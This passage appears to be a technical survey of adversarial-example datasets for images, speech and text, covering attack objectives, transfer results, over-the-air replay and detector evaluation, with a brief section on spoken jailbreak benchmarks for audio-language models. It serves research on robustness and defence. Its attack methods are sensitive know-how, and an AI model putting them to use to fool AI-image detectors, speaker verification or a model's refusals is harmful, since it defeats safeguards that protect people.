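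The labelling may have introduced a milder bias. The organisers labelled the photographs with a pretrained classifier and then checked the labels by hand. If they discarded mislabelled photographs instead of correcting the labels, the set would favour images that are easy for classifiers.

### DAmageNet, in two versions

DAmageNet supplies the adversarial half ready-made. Two quite different collections have had this name, and the revised one is much better documented. Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, made it from all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with VGG19 as the only surrogate. (One sentence in the paper calls the sources training images, but the adversarial files carry the names of validation images, so users can match each one to its original.)

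Their attack disturbs the network's attention heat map, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to the score for a given class. Chen and colleagues noticed that networks with different architectures have similar heat maps for the same photograph, and reasoned that an attack on the heat map should therefore transfer. Write h(x, y) for the map of image x and correct class y, and y₂ for the most probable of the other classes. The attack minimises

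log ‖h(x, y)‖₁ − log ‖h(x, y₂)‖₁ − λ · L(θ, x, y)

The first two terms shift attention from the correct class to the closest competing class. The last term raises the ordinary loss, and λ, which Chen and colleagues set to 1,000, balances the two effects.

Ordinary PGD samples computed on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 in 67.8% of cases, and samples from the attention attack did so in 78.4%. The rate rose to 90.5% when the attention attack also computed its gradients on copies of the image with the pixel values divided by powers of two. The dataset's samples come from this last version of the attack.

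The choice of surrogate mattered even more than the loss. With the plain attention attack, 79.8% of samples computed on VGG19 fooled Inception-v3, but only 45.9% of samples computed on Inception-v3 fooled VGG19. VGG19 was the best of the five surrogates tested for nearly every target, so it is a sensible choice for a dataset built with only one surrogate.

The size of the changes in DAmageNet is measured by root mean squared error (RMSE), the L2 distance between the clean and adversarial images divided by the square root of the number of values. An attack stopped once the RMSE passed 7 on the 0–255 brightness scale, and no single value could move by more than 25.5. The average RMSE in the dataset is 7.23. The limit of 25.5 is about three times the limit of 8 (usually written 8/255) common in tests of defences, so a network trained to resist 8/255 faces larger changes in DAmageNet than it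 was trained to handle.

Chen and colleagues tested 19 networks, and the table shows a selection of them. Its last column, calculated from the two error rates, gives the net loss of correct answers as a share of the correct answers on clean images.

| Network | Error on clean images | Error on DAmageNet | Correct answers lost, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (the surrogate) | 38.6% | 99.99% | almost 100% |
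| DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 96.1% | 95% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.7% | 93.9% | 90% |
| NASNet-Large | 17.8% | 86.3% | 83% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 22.9% | 82.2% | 77% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, trained on samples from several networks | 20.4% | 70.7% | 63% |
| ResNeXt-101 with feature denoising | 32.2% | 35.4% | 5% |

On DAmageNet, all 13 undefended networks had error rates above 85%. Five networks with adversarial training did only somewhat better, with error rates between 70.7% and 82.2%. A ResNeXt-101 with blocks that filter noise out of its internal features was the exception and lost very little accuracy. This could be because the network is robust or because it is so unlike VGG19 that the samples don't transfer to it, and testing on DAmageNet alone can't distinguish these explanations.

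Cleaning up the images before classification hardly helped. JPEG compression reduced ResNet-50's error from 93.9% to 91.9%. A defence that randomises the input raised the denoising network's error from 35.4% to 55.5%.

Chen, Huang and colleagues described the earlier version in *DAmageNet* (December 2019). It had 96,020 adversarial images in 1,000 folders, one for each ImageNet class. The changes to the images were about half as large, with an average RMSE of around 3.8, and 15 networks had error rates between 81.8% and 100.0% on them. The researchers did not name a surrogate and promised to explain the algorithm in a later paper, so this version fails the last of the four conditions for a valid pair.

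Two of the 2019 results call for caution. First, VGG19 misclassified only 5.1% of the clean originals, against 38.6% in the revised version, probably because the 2019 originals resemble or belong to the ImageNet training set, on which the tested networks were trained. Second, five networks, including architectures as different as VGG19, Xception and NASNet-Large, had error rates of 100.0% on the adversarial samples. In the revised set, only VGG19 and its close relative VGG16 had error rates above 97%. Error rates of 100% across several architectures are more typical of samples computed on those networks or filtered with them, although according to the 2019 paper the samples were made without access to the tested networks.

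Both papers give the same download page for DAmageNet, but error rates on the two versions can't be compared, so anyone reporting a score should state the number of images.

### UG100 and the smallest possible change

Fast attacks don't always find the smallest change that fools a network. *UG100 Dataset* (Marro and Lombardi, 2022) shows how far off they are, with results from six fast attacks, uniform random noise and an exact solver on about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The files include the distance each method reached, so users can compare the methods image by image.

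The solver, MIPVerify, works on networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore in one of two states, and the network is linear once every unit's state is fixed. The solver searches the combinations of states, discarding groups that can't contain a closer adversarial sample, until it has proved which sample is nearest.

This takes a lot of computation. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial sample within a given distance is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They therefore used tiny networks of about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They trained three architectures in three ways for each image set, and the whole process took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

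For each image, they compared the solver's distance with the shortest distance any fast method found. The latter was on average 4.09% longer on MNIST and 2.21% longer on CIFAR-10. The gap was smaller than one brightness step for about 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. Quicker settings, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer, gave similar average gaps of 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10.

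A straight line fitted to the two sets of distances explained more than 99% of the variation on average, so a tester could correct most of the overestimate without running the solver. Using several attacks helped, but three well-chosen ones gave most of the benefit. Dropping the fast gradient sign method and random noise made almost no difference.

These results support using fast attacks to measure robustness when the tester has full access to a small network. It is less clear that the results extend to large networks. The standard CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of clean images correctly, far below what ordinary networks achieve. Marro and Lombardi also left out the images for which the solver couldn't prove it had found the optimum, on average 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. The fast attacks may have done worse on those.

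Marro and Lombardi count a sample as adversarial if the network classifies it differently from the clean image, whatever the correct label is. When the network misclassifies the clean image, the nearest adversarial sample may therefore be one it classifies correctly.

UG100 is a poor source of samples for testing other models. The nearest adversarial sample to an image only just crosses the boundary between two classes on its own network, so there is little reason to expect another network to misclassify it. The dataset is best used for testing new attacks. A researcher can run an attack on the same images and networks, which Marro and Lombardi also published, and compare the size of its perturbations with the known minimum.

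### RAID, for detectors of AI-generated images

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) applied the ensemble method to systems that judge whether an image is real or AI-generated. They started with 4,800 real images from LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web. The image generator DeepFloyd IF and three versions of Stable Diffusion each made a counterpart to every real image from its caption. This produced 19,200 generated images, for a total of 24,000 clean images including the real ones.

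They attacked all 24,000 images, including the real ones, at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. They used three attacks: PGD, a variant called APGD, and CWA, which its inventors designed specifically for ensembles. The result is 24,000 × 3 × 3 = 216,000 adversarial images. (An unaltered generated image is the clean sample of its own pair, and its correct label is "generated".)

Each attack used seven surrogate detectors and averaged their losses. Three of the detectors use features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Three are more conventional convolutional networks, and the seventh evaluates patches of 9×9 pixels. Some of the published detectors did badly on the clean images, so Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four of them before attacking. PGD ran for only ten steps, because longer attacks tend to overfit the surrogates, and tripling the number of steps changed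 the result by less than five points.

#### A different meaning of attack success

RAID's results use AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher "generated" score than a randomly chosen real one. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that ranks every real image above every generated one gets 0. Eddoubi and colleagues define attack success rate from this:

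ASR = 100 × (AUROC on clean − AUROC on adversarial) / AUROC on clean

The ASR here is the relative drop in the detector's ranking score, not the share of images that fool it. A detector whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.50 is reduced to guessing, but the ASR is only 44%. Values much above 50% mean that the detector tends to rank real images as more artificial than generated ones. The ASR is negative if an attack improves the ranking.

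AUROC can fall this far partly because the attack alters both classes, pushing generated images towards "real" and real images towards "generated". Someone spreading fake pictures would normally alter only the fakes. RAID therefore tests detectors under harsher conditions than that attacker would create, though users can calculate accuracy on the generated images alone.

#### Known, related and unfamiliar detectors

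The results at ε = 16/255, all with PGD, show how much an attack loses as the target becomes less familiar.

| Setting | Detectors | AUROC under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, attack on the target itself | The 7 surrogates | 0.00–0.05 | 93.7–100% |
| Leave-one-out, attack on the other six | The 7 surrogates | 0.02–0.36 | 54.7–97.6% |
| Released images, detectors that the makers built | 4 others | 0.65–0.75 | 12.6–27.7% |
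| Released images, independently trained detectors | 5 others | 0.15–0.67 | 20.0–81.1% |

The average attack success rate (ASR) in the leave-one-out test is 81.7%. For the nine detectors in the last two rows, the average is about 31% and the median is 22%. Two detectors, OmniAID at 81.1% and DDA at 62.9%, raise the second average. None of the other seven exceeded 28%.

The attacks on single surrogates suggest why leave-one-out transfer looks so much better. Samples computed on one CLIP-based detector reduced the AUROC of the two other CLIP-based detectors by more than 90%, but that of two convolutional detectors by only about 5%. When Eddoubi and colleagues removed a detector from the ensemble, a similar one usually remained. The patch-based detector, which is not closely similar to any of the other six, had the lowest leave-one-out ASR, at 54.7%. Leave-one-out results are therefore a better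 guide to transfer to new detectors of familiar kinds than to detectors of unfamiliar kinds.

One well-chosen surrogate can beat an ensemble. Against one of the convolutional detectors, samples computed on the model most closely related to it had an ASR of 99.3%, compared with 73.5% for samples from the six-detector ensemble. But choosing that surrogate requires knowing the type of target, which the makers of a public dataset can't know.

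Simple averaging isn't always the best way to combine surrogates. In the leave-one-out test, CWA averaged 89.6% at 16/255, against 81.7% for PGD. Its lead was larger at 8/255, but the two were about equal at 32/255. Eddoubi and colleagues contrast this with TransferBench, a comparison of 13 ensemble attacks in which plain averaging matched or beat more elaborate methods.

They also tested two commercial detectors on 50 generated images. Sightengine's accuracy fell from 66% on the clean versions to zero on the adversarial ones, and Hive's fell from 60% to 44%. Fifty images are too few for a precise estimate, but the results show that the samples can fool a closed system.

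#### Noise, visibility and compression

Any disturbance might confuse a detector, so Eddoubi and colleagues ran a control with Gaussian noise clipped to the same budgets. Averaged over the seven surrogates, the noise had an ASR of 9.8% to 15.9%, depending on the budget, compared with 64.8% to 86.8% for the leave-one-out attack on the same images.

The case is weaker for the detectors outside the ensemble. Three of the four that the makers built had an ASR of 12.6% to 14.7% at 16/255, which is in the range that plain noise produced on the surrogates. That noise was also somewhat weaker than the attack could be, because clipped Gaussian noise has a typical size of about 0.72ε, while an attack can change every value by the full ε. The three detectors were not tested with noise, so their losses might have little to do with the adversarial pattern.

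The changes are often measurable and probably visible. Eddoubi and colleagues used SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, and LPIPS, a learned measure of difference. Identical images score 1 on SSIM and 0 on LPIPS.

| Budget | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

They explicitly decline to call the changes imperceptible, but recommend that users report results at the larger distortion budgets, 16/255 and 32/255. This is defensible for a stress test, but describing those results as the effect of invisible changes would be misleading.

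Saving the adversarial images as PNG files changed AUROC by at most 0.01, so rounding to 8 bits makes little difference at these budgets. At 16/255, however, JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the leave-one-out ASR on the CLIP-based detectors from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%. ASR fell much less on the convolutional detectors. Social media sites routinely compress and resize uploads, so RAID's scores may overstate how well these particular files would fool detectors there, though an attacker could design samples to survive compression.

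### Patches and the missing twin

A patch attack changes only a small area of an image. The size of the patch is limited, but the pixels inside it can change by any amount, and the result is usually obvious. A matching clean image is easy to keep if the patch is added digitally, but much harder to get if the patch is printed and photographed.

In 2022, Pintor and colleagues published ImageNet-Patch, a dataset of images with digital patches. They optimised a small number of patches to fool several networks and applied them, with random rotations and shifts, to ImageNet photographs. Each patched image therefore has a clean counterpart, the original photograph. They tested the patches on 127 models, relying on transfer between models, as DAmageNet does.

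APRICOT does not pair its adversarial images with clean versions. Braunegg and colleagues (2020) printed adversarial patches designed to make object detectors detect objects that weren't there, and took more than 1,000 photographs of them in public places. These photographs capture real lighting, distance and camera angle, which digitally pasted patches can only imitate. A second photograph from the same spot without the patch would be close to a clean version, but the light and passers-by could change between the two.

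A patch dataset from April 2026 has 4,000 clean images and 40,000 patched ones, which may mean there are ten patched versions of each clean image. If so, users should group all versions of a photograph together when calculating error bars. The totals alone don't show whether users can match each patched file to its original.

### When only people can judge the change

Some attacks limit neither how much each pixel changes nor how much of the image is altered. They may recolour an object or use an image generator to redraw part of the scene. Such changes can produce a large pixel distance without making the label wrong or the image unnatural, as when a red car becomes blue. Dataset makers therefore have to ask people to judge both the label and the image's naturalness.

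A 2021 competition for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet classifiers used human judges to penalise images that had lost their content or looked badly damaged, because an attacker could fool a classifier by destroying the picture. The judges' scores are reasonable for ranking entries in one contest, but another panel with different instructions might set a different standard.

Fazlija and colleagues (2025) designed SCOOTER to make these judgements comparable between studies. It gives researchers a standard rating task, guidance on how many people to recruit and a statistical test of whether altered images look as authentic as real ones. The test requires the ratings to be close enough to count as equivalent. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a study with very few raters would nearly always find none.

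In a test with 346 participants, none of six attacks produced images that people rated as equivalent to real photographs. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, the kind of image generator behind Stable Diffusion. GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, did the same task and consistently spotted the altered images for only four of the six attacks. The published dataset contains about 3,000 real images, 7,000 adversarial ones and more than 34,000 human ratings.

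## Audio datasets and attacks played through loudspeakers

A digital recording of speech, or waveform, is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second, that traces the air pressure at the microphone. An attacker can add a small perturbation to these numbers, much as to the pixels of a photograph. But the model may output a whole sentence, or a judgement about who is speaking, instead of one label from a short list. The altered recording may also have to reach the model through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, all of which change it again.

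Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a network that turns speech into text. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a "blank". To produce a transcript, it merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks, so "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". Many frame sequences produce the same phrase, so the loss ℓ adds up the probabilities of all of them and takes the negative logarithm of the total. The attack minimises

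‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)

Here t is the attacker's chosen phrase, and c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation quiet and making the attack succeed. The attack caps the loudness of δ and lowers the cap after each success, until it can find no quieter solution. A single step of the fast gradient sign method could make DeepSpeech transcribe a phrase incorrectly, but couldn't make it output a phrase the attacker chose.

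Carlini and Wagner counted a success only if the transcript matched the chosen phrase exactly. They had little interest in untargeted attacks, since a system that writes "sentense" for "sentence" doesn't help an attacker much. Partial success needs another score, usually the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of words that the model substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the reference text. The word error rate shows how much the attack damaged the output if the reference is the true transcript, and how close the attack came to its goal if the reference is the attacker's phrase. A dataset of such attacks therefore needs to record both texts.

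Speaker verification has a simpler output, which is whether to accept a speaker's claimed identity. The system compares a test recording with an earlier recording of the claimed speaker and accepts the claim if a similarity score passes a threshold. In a targeted attack, the attacker alters one person's recording until the system accepts it as somebody else's. The correct answer is still "different speaker" unless the change makes the voice sound like the other person's to a listener.

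### Decibels and listeners

Carlini and Wagner measured distortion by comparing the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the recording:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀( max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ| )

The result is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the recording. Their average was −31 dB, so the perturbation's peak was about 2.8% of the recording's. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% range was −15 dB to −45 dB, or about 18% to 0.6%.

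A measure based on peaks does not account for where in the recording the noise falls. A steady hiss that nobody notices under a loud syllable may be obvious in the pause after it. Carlini and Wagner called their perturbations nearly inaudible, but a year later Qin, Carlini and colleagues wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) that people could easily identify the perturbations in existing targeted attacks. Qin and colleagues used auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it, and confirmed with listeners that their changes were effectively imperceptible. Their attack still succeeded every time on full sentences.

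In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), listeners transcribed the adversarial recordings and rated their sound quality against the unmodified originals. The transcripts test whether people still hear the original words, as they must for a pair to be valid. The quality ratings matter only if the threat model requires the attack to go unnoticed.

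### The early speech samples

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips from Mozilla's Common Voice, a public speech collection, and attacked each with ten randomly chosen target phrases. All 1,000 attacks succeeded. Each adversarial sample took about an hour to compute on a single graphics card, or a few minutes on average when they ran ten at once.

In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a smaller model that recognises single words such as "yes" and "stop". They chose 50 one-second clips of each of ten words from the Speech Commands dataset and tried to make the model recognise every clip as each of the other nine words, which gave 4,500 files. Their attack uses only the model's output probabilities. It makes many noisy copies of a clip, favours those that score highest for the target word, mixes them, adds a little more noise and repeats, for up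 to 500 rounds. The attack succeeded 87% of the time.

This attack changes only the lowest 8 of each value's 16 bits, which limits the change to less than 1% of full scale. The limit is the same for every clip, so the noise can still be fairly loud relative to a quiet recording. Alzantot and colleagues had 23 people label 1,500 of the successful clips. The listeners heard the original word in 89% of cases, the attacker's word in 0.6% and something else in 9.4%. By these figures, about a tenth of the clips had lost their correct label, but some of that may be ordinary mishearing, since there is no matching figure for the unaltered clips.

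The Carlini and Wagner samples are also fragile. Random noise too weak to change how DeepSpeech transcribes normal speech is enough to remove the attacker's phrase. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) reports the same weakness in most of them. Carlini and Wagner could make samples that survived such noise or MP3 compression, but the perturbations had to be about 10 dB louder for noise (roughly three times the amplitude) and 15 dB louder for MP3 (roughly six times). Converting the original files to MP3 before testing may therefore stop many of them from working.

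Later researchers used these samples and attacks mainly to test detectors. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, transcribed the first part of a recording on its own and compared the result with the start of the full transcript. The two transcripts usually match for normal speech but not for an adversarial sample, whose perturbation was computed for the whole clip. On the Carlini and Wagner data, this method had an AUROC of 0.936.

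Other detection studies took their normal speech from other sources. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) used 2,400 normal clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and 2,400 adversarial clips. Of the adversarial clips, 990 came from an earlier release, apparently Carlini and Wagner's. If those 990 were made from Common Voice clips, the two classes differ in the source of their recordings as well as in the adversarial changes.

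Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, used the two early attacks to build public sets of 900 and 1,800 adversarial clips, each with an equal number of normal ones. To avoid repeating any speech in the first set, they chose normal clips other than the ones they had attacked, so that set lacks the clean originals of its adversarial clips. Their detector was over 98% accurate on the attack it was trained on. When it was trained on one attack and tested on the other, its accuracy was 82% in one direction and 49% in the other, which is no better than guessing. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022) reuses these sets.

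### From files to loudspeakers

The attacks described so far send a file straight to the model. An over-the-air attack plays the file aloud, and the target system picks it up through a microphone. The loudspeaker and microphone alter the balance of frequencies, the room adds echoes, and other sounds mix in. Carlini and Wagner's samples stopped working when played this way.

Attackers can prepare for these distortions by simulating them while they compute the perturbation. Qin and colleagues made samples that still worked after realistic simulated distortion. *Imperio* (2019) simulated many rooms to compute its samples, then played them in real rooms to Kaldi, a speech recognition system. Some attacks worked even in a room whose characteristics the attacker hadn't known, and with no direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. Replay is therefore not a dependable defence, but a dataset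 that contains only files can't be used to measure how much protection replay gives.

### AdvSV

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AdvSV*, built a dataset of replayed attacks on speaker verification. Their source was the standard test list of VoxCeleb1, a widely used speech collection. Each entry on the list, called a trial, names two recordings to compare, and 18,860 trials have recordings by different speakers. To keep the work of playing and recording manageable, they retained about a quarter of these. The size of the dataset is then a product:

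4,368 trials × 4 models × 2 attacks × 3 loudspeakers × 3 phones = 314,496 recordings

The four speaker-verification models are ECAPA-TDNN, RawNet3, ResNetSE34V2 and XVector. The two attacks are PGD against a single model and PGD against three models at once, with the fourth held back as an unseen target. The loudspeakers cost about $300, $90 and $50. The phones, one iOS and two Android, cost about $900, $750 and $310. Every recording was made in the same soundproof studio with the phone 30 cm from the loudspeaker, so the dataset tests differences between devices but not between rooms or distances.

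Each trial accounts for 72 of the recordings, which users should group together when they calculate error bars.

The table gives attack success rates. The ranges for replayed samples cover the nine combinations of loudspeaker and phone.

| Target model | Computed on the target, sent as a file | Computed on the target, replayed | Computed on the other three, sent as a file | Computed on the other three, replayed |
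|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 100% | 99.7–100% | 62.3% | 45.8–54.3% |
| RawNet3 | 98.9% | 17.2–31.9% | 86.0% | 67.9–84.1% |
| ResNetSE34V2 | 100% | 99.6–100% | 62.5% | 49.7–58.2% |
| XVector | 100% | 98.7–100% | 79.5% | 55.5–71.9% |

Samples computed on a single model other than the target succeeded less often, at rates between 8.8% and 62.5% when supplied as files. For three of the four models, replay hardly changed the success rate of samples computed on the target itself.

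Samples computed on RawNet3 nearly always worked as files but mostly failed after replay, while samples computed on the other three models survived replay fairly well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed limit of 20 attack steps, which they consider too low for RawNet3. The limit seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 98.9% of the files succeeded, unless many of them only just passed the threshold. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that introduced AdvSV 2.0, instead attributes the failures to RawNet3's design. RawNet3 learns its own features from the raw waveform, whereas the other models use features modelled on human hearing, which replay distorts less.

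The 2023 paper gives the size and number of attack steps but no perturbation budget, and it reports no listening test. Users who need to know how audible the attacks are will have to measure the perturbations or listen to the samples themselves.

### What the detector had learned

Wang and colleagues also trained a detector for AdvSV using only genuine speech, and it flags anything that looks different. They tested it in four ways and reported the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses attacks as often as it wrongly flags genuine speech. Where there are two figures, the first is for the single-model attack and the second is for the three-model attack.

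| Genuine speech used for training | What the detector had to flag | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Not replayed | Replayed speech with no attack | 6.66% |
| Not replayed | Attacks sent as files | 66.73%, 69.83% |
| Not replayed | Replayed attacks | 3.49%, 3.20% |
| Replayed | Replayed attacks | 33.53%, 34.61% |

The detector had mostly learned to recognise replay, so the third row does not show that these attacks are easy to detect. In the first row, the detector also flagged replayed speech that nobody had attacked, with an EER of only 6.66%. Without replay, it did worse than guessing on the attacks. Once its training speech had also gone through loudspeakers and phones, replay was no longer unusual, and the error rate rose about tenfold.

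The paper is inconsistent about whether the genuine test speech in the last row was replayed. According to the text, only the training speech changed from the third row, but a label in the table suggests that the genuine test speech was replayed too. If it was, the figures of about 34% come from a fair comparison between replayed genuine speech and replayed attacks; otherwise, they mix the effect of the attack with the effect of replay. In either case, the low error rate in the third row depended on replay, because it disappeared when the detector learned to treat replay as normal.

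The EER varied widely around the 34% average, depending on the devices used. For the single-model attack, it ranged from 2.3% with the medium-priced loudspeaker and the more expensive Android phone to 65.1% with the cheapest loudspeaker and the iOS phone.

The clean counterpart of a replayed adversarial recording is the same clip without the perturbation, played through the same loudspeaker and recorded on the same phone in the same position. The original file is the counterpart of the adversarial file before replay. All 314,496 recordings in AdvSV's stated total are adversarial. Wang and colleagues replayed some genuine speech for their detection tests, but the total doesn't include it. A user who compares the recordings with the VoxCeleb1 originals will see the combined effects of the attack and the replay.

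The lack of a replayed clean clip also affects attack success rates, because a poor loudspeaker alone might push a similarity score over or under the threshold. The 2025 follow-up accounts for this by counting an over-the-air attack as successful only if, after both clips are replayed, the system rejects the clean one and accepts the adversarial one.

Matching the two halves removes one shortcut but not every shortcut. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification*, made one adversarial version of each genuine VoxCeleb1 test clip, about 4,500 of each, with no replay. They also split the data by speaker, so that no clip had its twin on the other side of the split. Their detector had an EER of 0.18% on the attack it was trained on and 50.55% on a different one. It had learned the marks of one attack method, which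 at least belong to the attack and not to the recording equipment. (They altered the acoustic features that the model computes from the sound, so their adversarial samples aren't recordings that anyone could play.)

### AdvSV 2.0 and ASVspoof 5

AdvSV 2.0 contains 629,735 recordings, almost 800 hours in total. It uses speech from Libri-Light, a large audiobook collection, with one different-speaker trial for each of 5,669 speakers. Unlike the total stated for the first version, this count includes the 45,352 adversarial files themselves, so users can trace an attack from the file to its replayed versions.

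The new version also adds attacks designed for replay. Wang and colleagues played 10,300 clean clips from another speech collection, VCTK, through their equipment and trained a network to predict how each combination of loudspeaker and phone changes a recording. The attack uses this network when computing the perturbation. Against RawNet3, the success rate after replay rose from 33.5% to 66.9% for samples computed on RawNet3 itself. Against ECAPA-TDNN, it rose from 57.8% to 75.8% for samples computed on the other three models. These attacks could change any value in the recording by at most 1% of full scale, which also made them quieter than AdvSV's could be.

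The best detector on AdvSV 2.0 had an equal error rate (EER) of 11.2%, which is probably better evidence of how well it recognises replayed attacks than of how well it recognises perturbations. More than 90% of the dataset's recordings are replays, but the genuine test speech came from Libri-Light and VoxCeleb2, and the paper doesn't describe replaying it. The detector also wrongly flagged 19.9% of the genuine clips from VoxCeleb2, which come from YouTube, but only 2.6% of the audiobook clips from Libri-Light, so recording conditions clearly affect its results.

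The *ASVspoof 5* database (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) comes from a series of challenges on detecting fake speech and contains about 189,000 genuine recordings and 815,000 fake ones. Seven of the sixteen kinds of attack in the evaluation data are adversarial. The organisers made these by filtering synthetic or converted speech. The Malafide filter weakens detectors of fake speech, and the Malacopula filter helps fake speech get past speaker verification.

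When an attack filters speech that is already fake, the clean sample is the unfiltered fake, and the correct answer for both versions is "fake". Comparing the filtered version with genuine speech would mix the effects of synthesis and filtering.

The database only partly supports the proper comparison. For five of the seven adversarial attacks, the evaluation data also include the unfiltered method. For the other two, the unfiltered method appears only in the development data, which have different speakers. Even where both versions are present, a filtered clip and its unfiltered counterpart may also differ in compression, because the organisers applied various kinds of compression to the recordings.

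Filtering made some fakes more dangerous. DiffVC, a voice-conversion method, was the least effective attack on the organisers' speaker-verification system, but it became more threatening when Malacopula was added. The attacks as a whole seriously degraded the baseline detectors' performance, though the 54 participating teams improved substantially on those baselines. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) reports experiments on the database, which suggests that researchers could still obtain it a year after the challenge.

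| Set | Adversarial recordings | Clean version | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 1,000 files | 100 Common Voice test clips | Code and data released |
| Alzantot and colleagues | 4,500 files, including failed attacks | 500 Speech Commands clips | Code and audio examples released |
| Samizade and colleagues | 900 and 1,800 files | Normal clips supplied, but not as twins | Code and data released |
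| AdvSV | 314,496 replayed | Files in VoxCeleb1, no replayed twins in the total | Promised under a CC-BY licence |
| AdvSV 2.0 | 45,352 files and 584,383 replayed | Files in Libri-Light, no replayed twins in the total | Described as open-source |
| ASVspoof 5 | Seven of 16 evaluation attacks | Unfiltered fakes, for some attacks | In use in 2025 |

### Newer benchmarks and speech for language models

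*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) cites two newer benchmarks. Speech Robust Bench tests the robustness of speech recognition. JALMBench tests jailbreaks against language models that accept audio, where a jailbreak is an attempt to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. A general robustness benchmark may contain corrupted samples instead of adversarial ones, as ImageNet-C does.

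*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) converts 200 written requests from JailbreakBench, 100 harmful and 100 benign, into generated speech. It evaluates models including Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral. The benign requests test whether a model that refuses attacks also refuses ordinary users. The two sets are not clean and adversarial versions of the same requests, because a model should answer the benign requests and refuse the harmful ones.

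The clean counterpart of a spoken jailbreak is the same harmful request, spoken in the same voice without the attack. If a tester compares the attacked speech with the written request instead, any difference could come from the attack or from the switch to speech. AdvSV's detector results similarly mixed the effect of the perturbation with that of the loudspeaker.

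## Text datasets and whether the meaning survives

Changing one letter turns "the exhibition is now worth seeing" into "the exhibition is not worth seeing". This also changes the correct answer for a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive or negative. A one-letter change is the smallest possible edit, so any limit that lets an attacker change any one letter also allows this one. Text therefore has no equivalent of the small ε that keeps an image's label unchanged. Large edits can also preserve the meaning, since a good paraphrase may replace nearly every word.

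Dataset makers therefore have to check the meaning itself, which isn't quite the same as checking the label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that distinguishes modern English from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. More often, the meaning changes and the label stays the same. For example, turning "a superb thriller" into "a superb comedy" leaves the sentiment positive.

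### Characters, words and sentences

Character-level attacks use misspellings that readers can correct but a model can't. TextBugger finds the words that matter most to the model's prediction and misspells them, for example by changing "foolish" to "fo01ish". It can insert a space, delete a letter, swap two letters, or replace a letter with a lookalike or one next to it on the keyboard. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists four main benchmarks with adversarial misspellings. TextBugger generated the misspellings in all four, so they aren't four independent tests.

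Word-level attacks replace words with synonyms. TextFooler ranks the words in a sentence by importance and tries substitutes until the prediction changes. In a question about losing weight, it replaced "chest" with "torso", which is harmless. But in a film review, it changed "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction switched from positive to negative, which is arguably correct because the review's meaning had changed too.

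Attacks on whole sentences rephrase them or add text. One trains a network to paraphrase a sentence into a specified grammatical structure. Another, StressTest, adds "and true is true" to the end of a statement, which makes it odd but doesn't change what it claims.

### What automatic checks can catch

Most attacks check each candidate edit during the search. The simplest check limits the number of characters or the share of words that may change. A grammar checker can reject edits that introduce errors. To check meaning, attacks usually compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences, by their cosine similarity:

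cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

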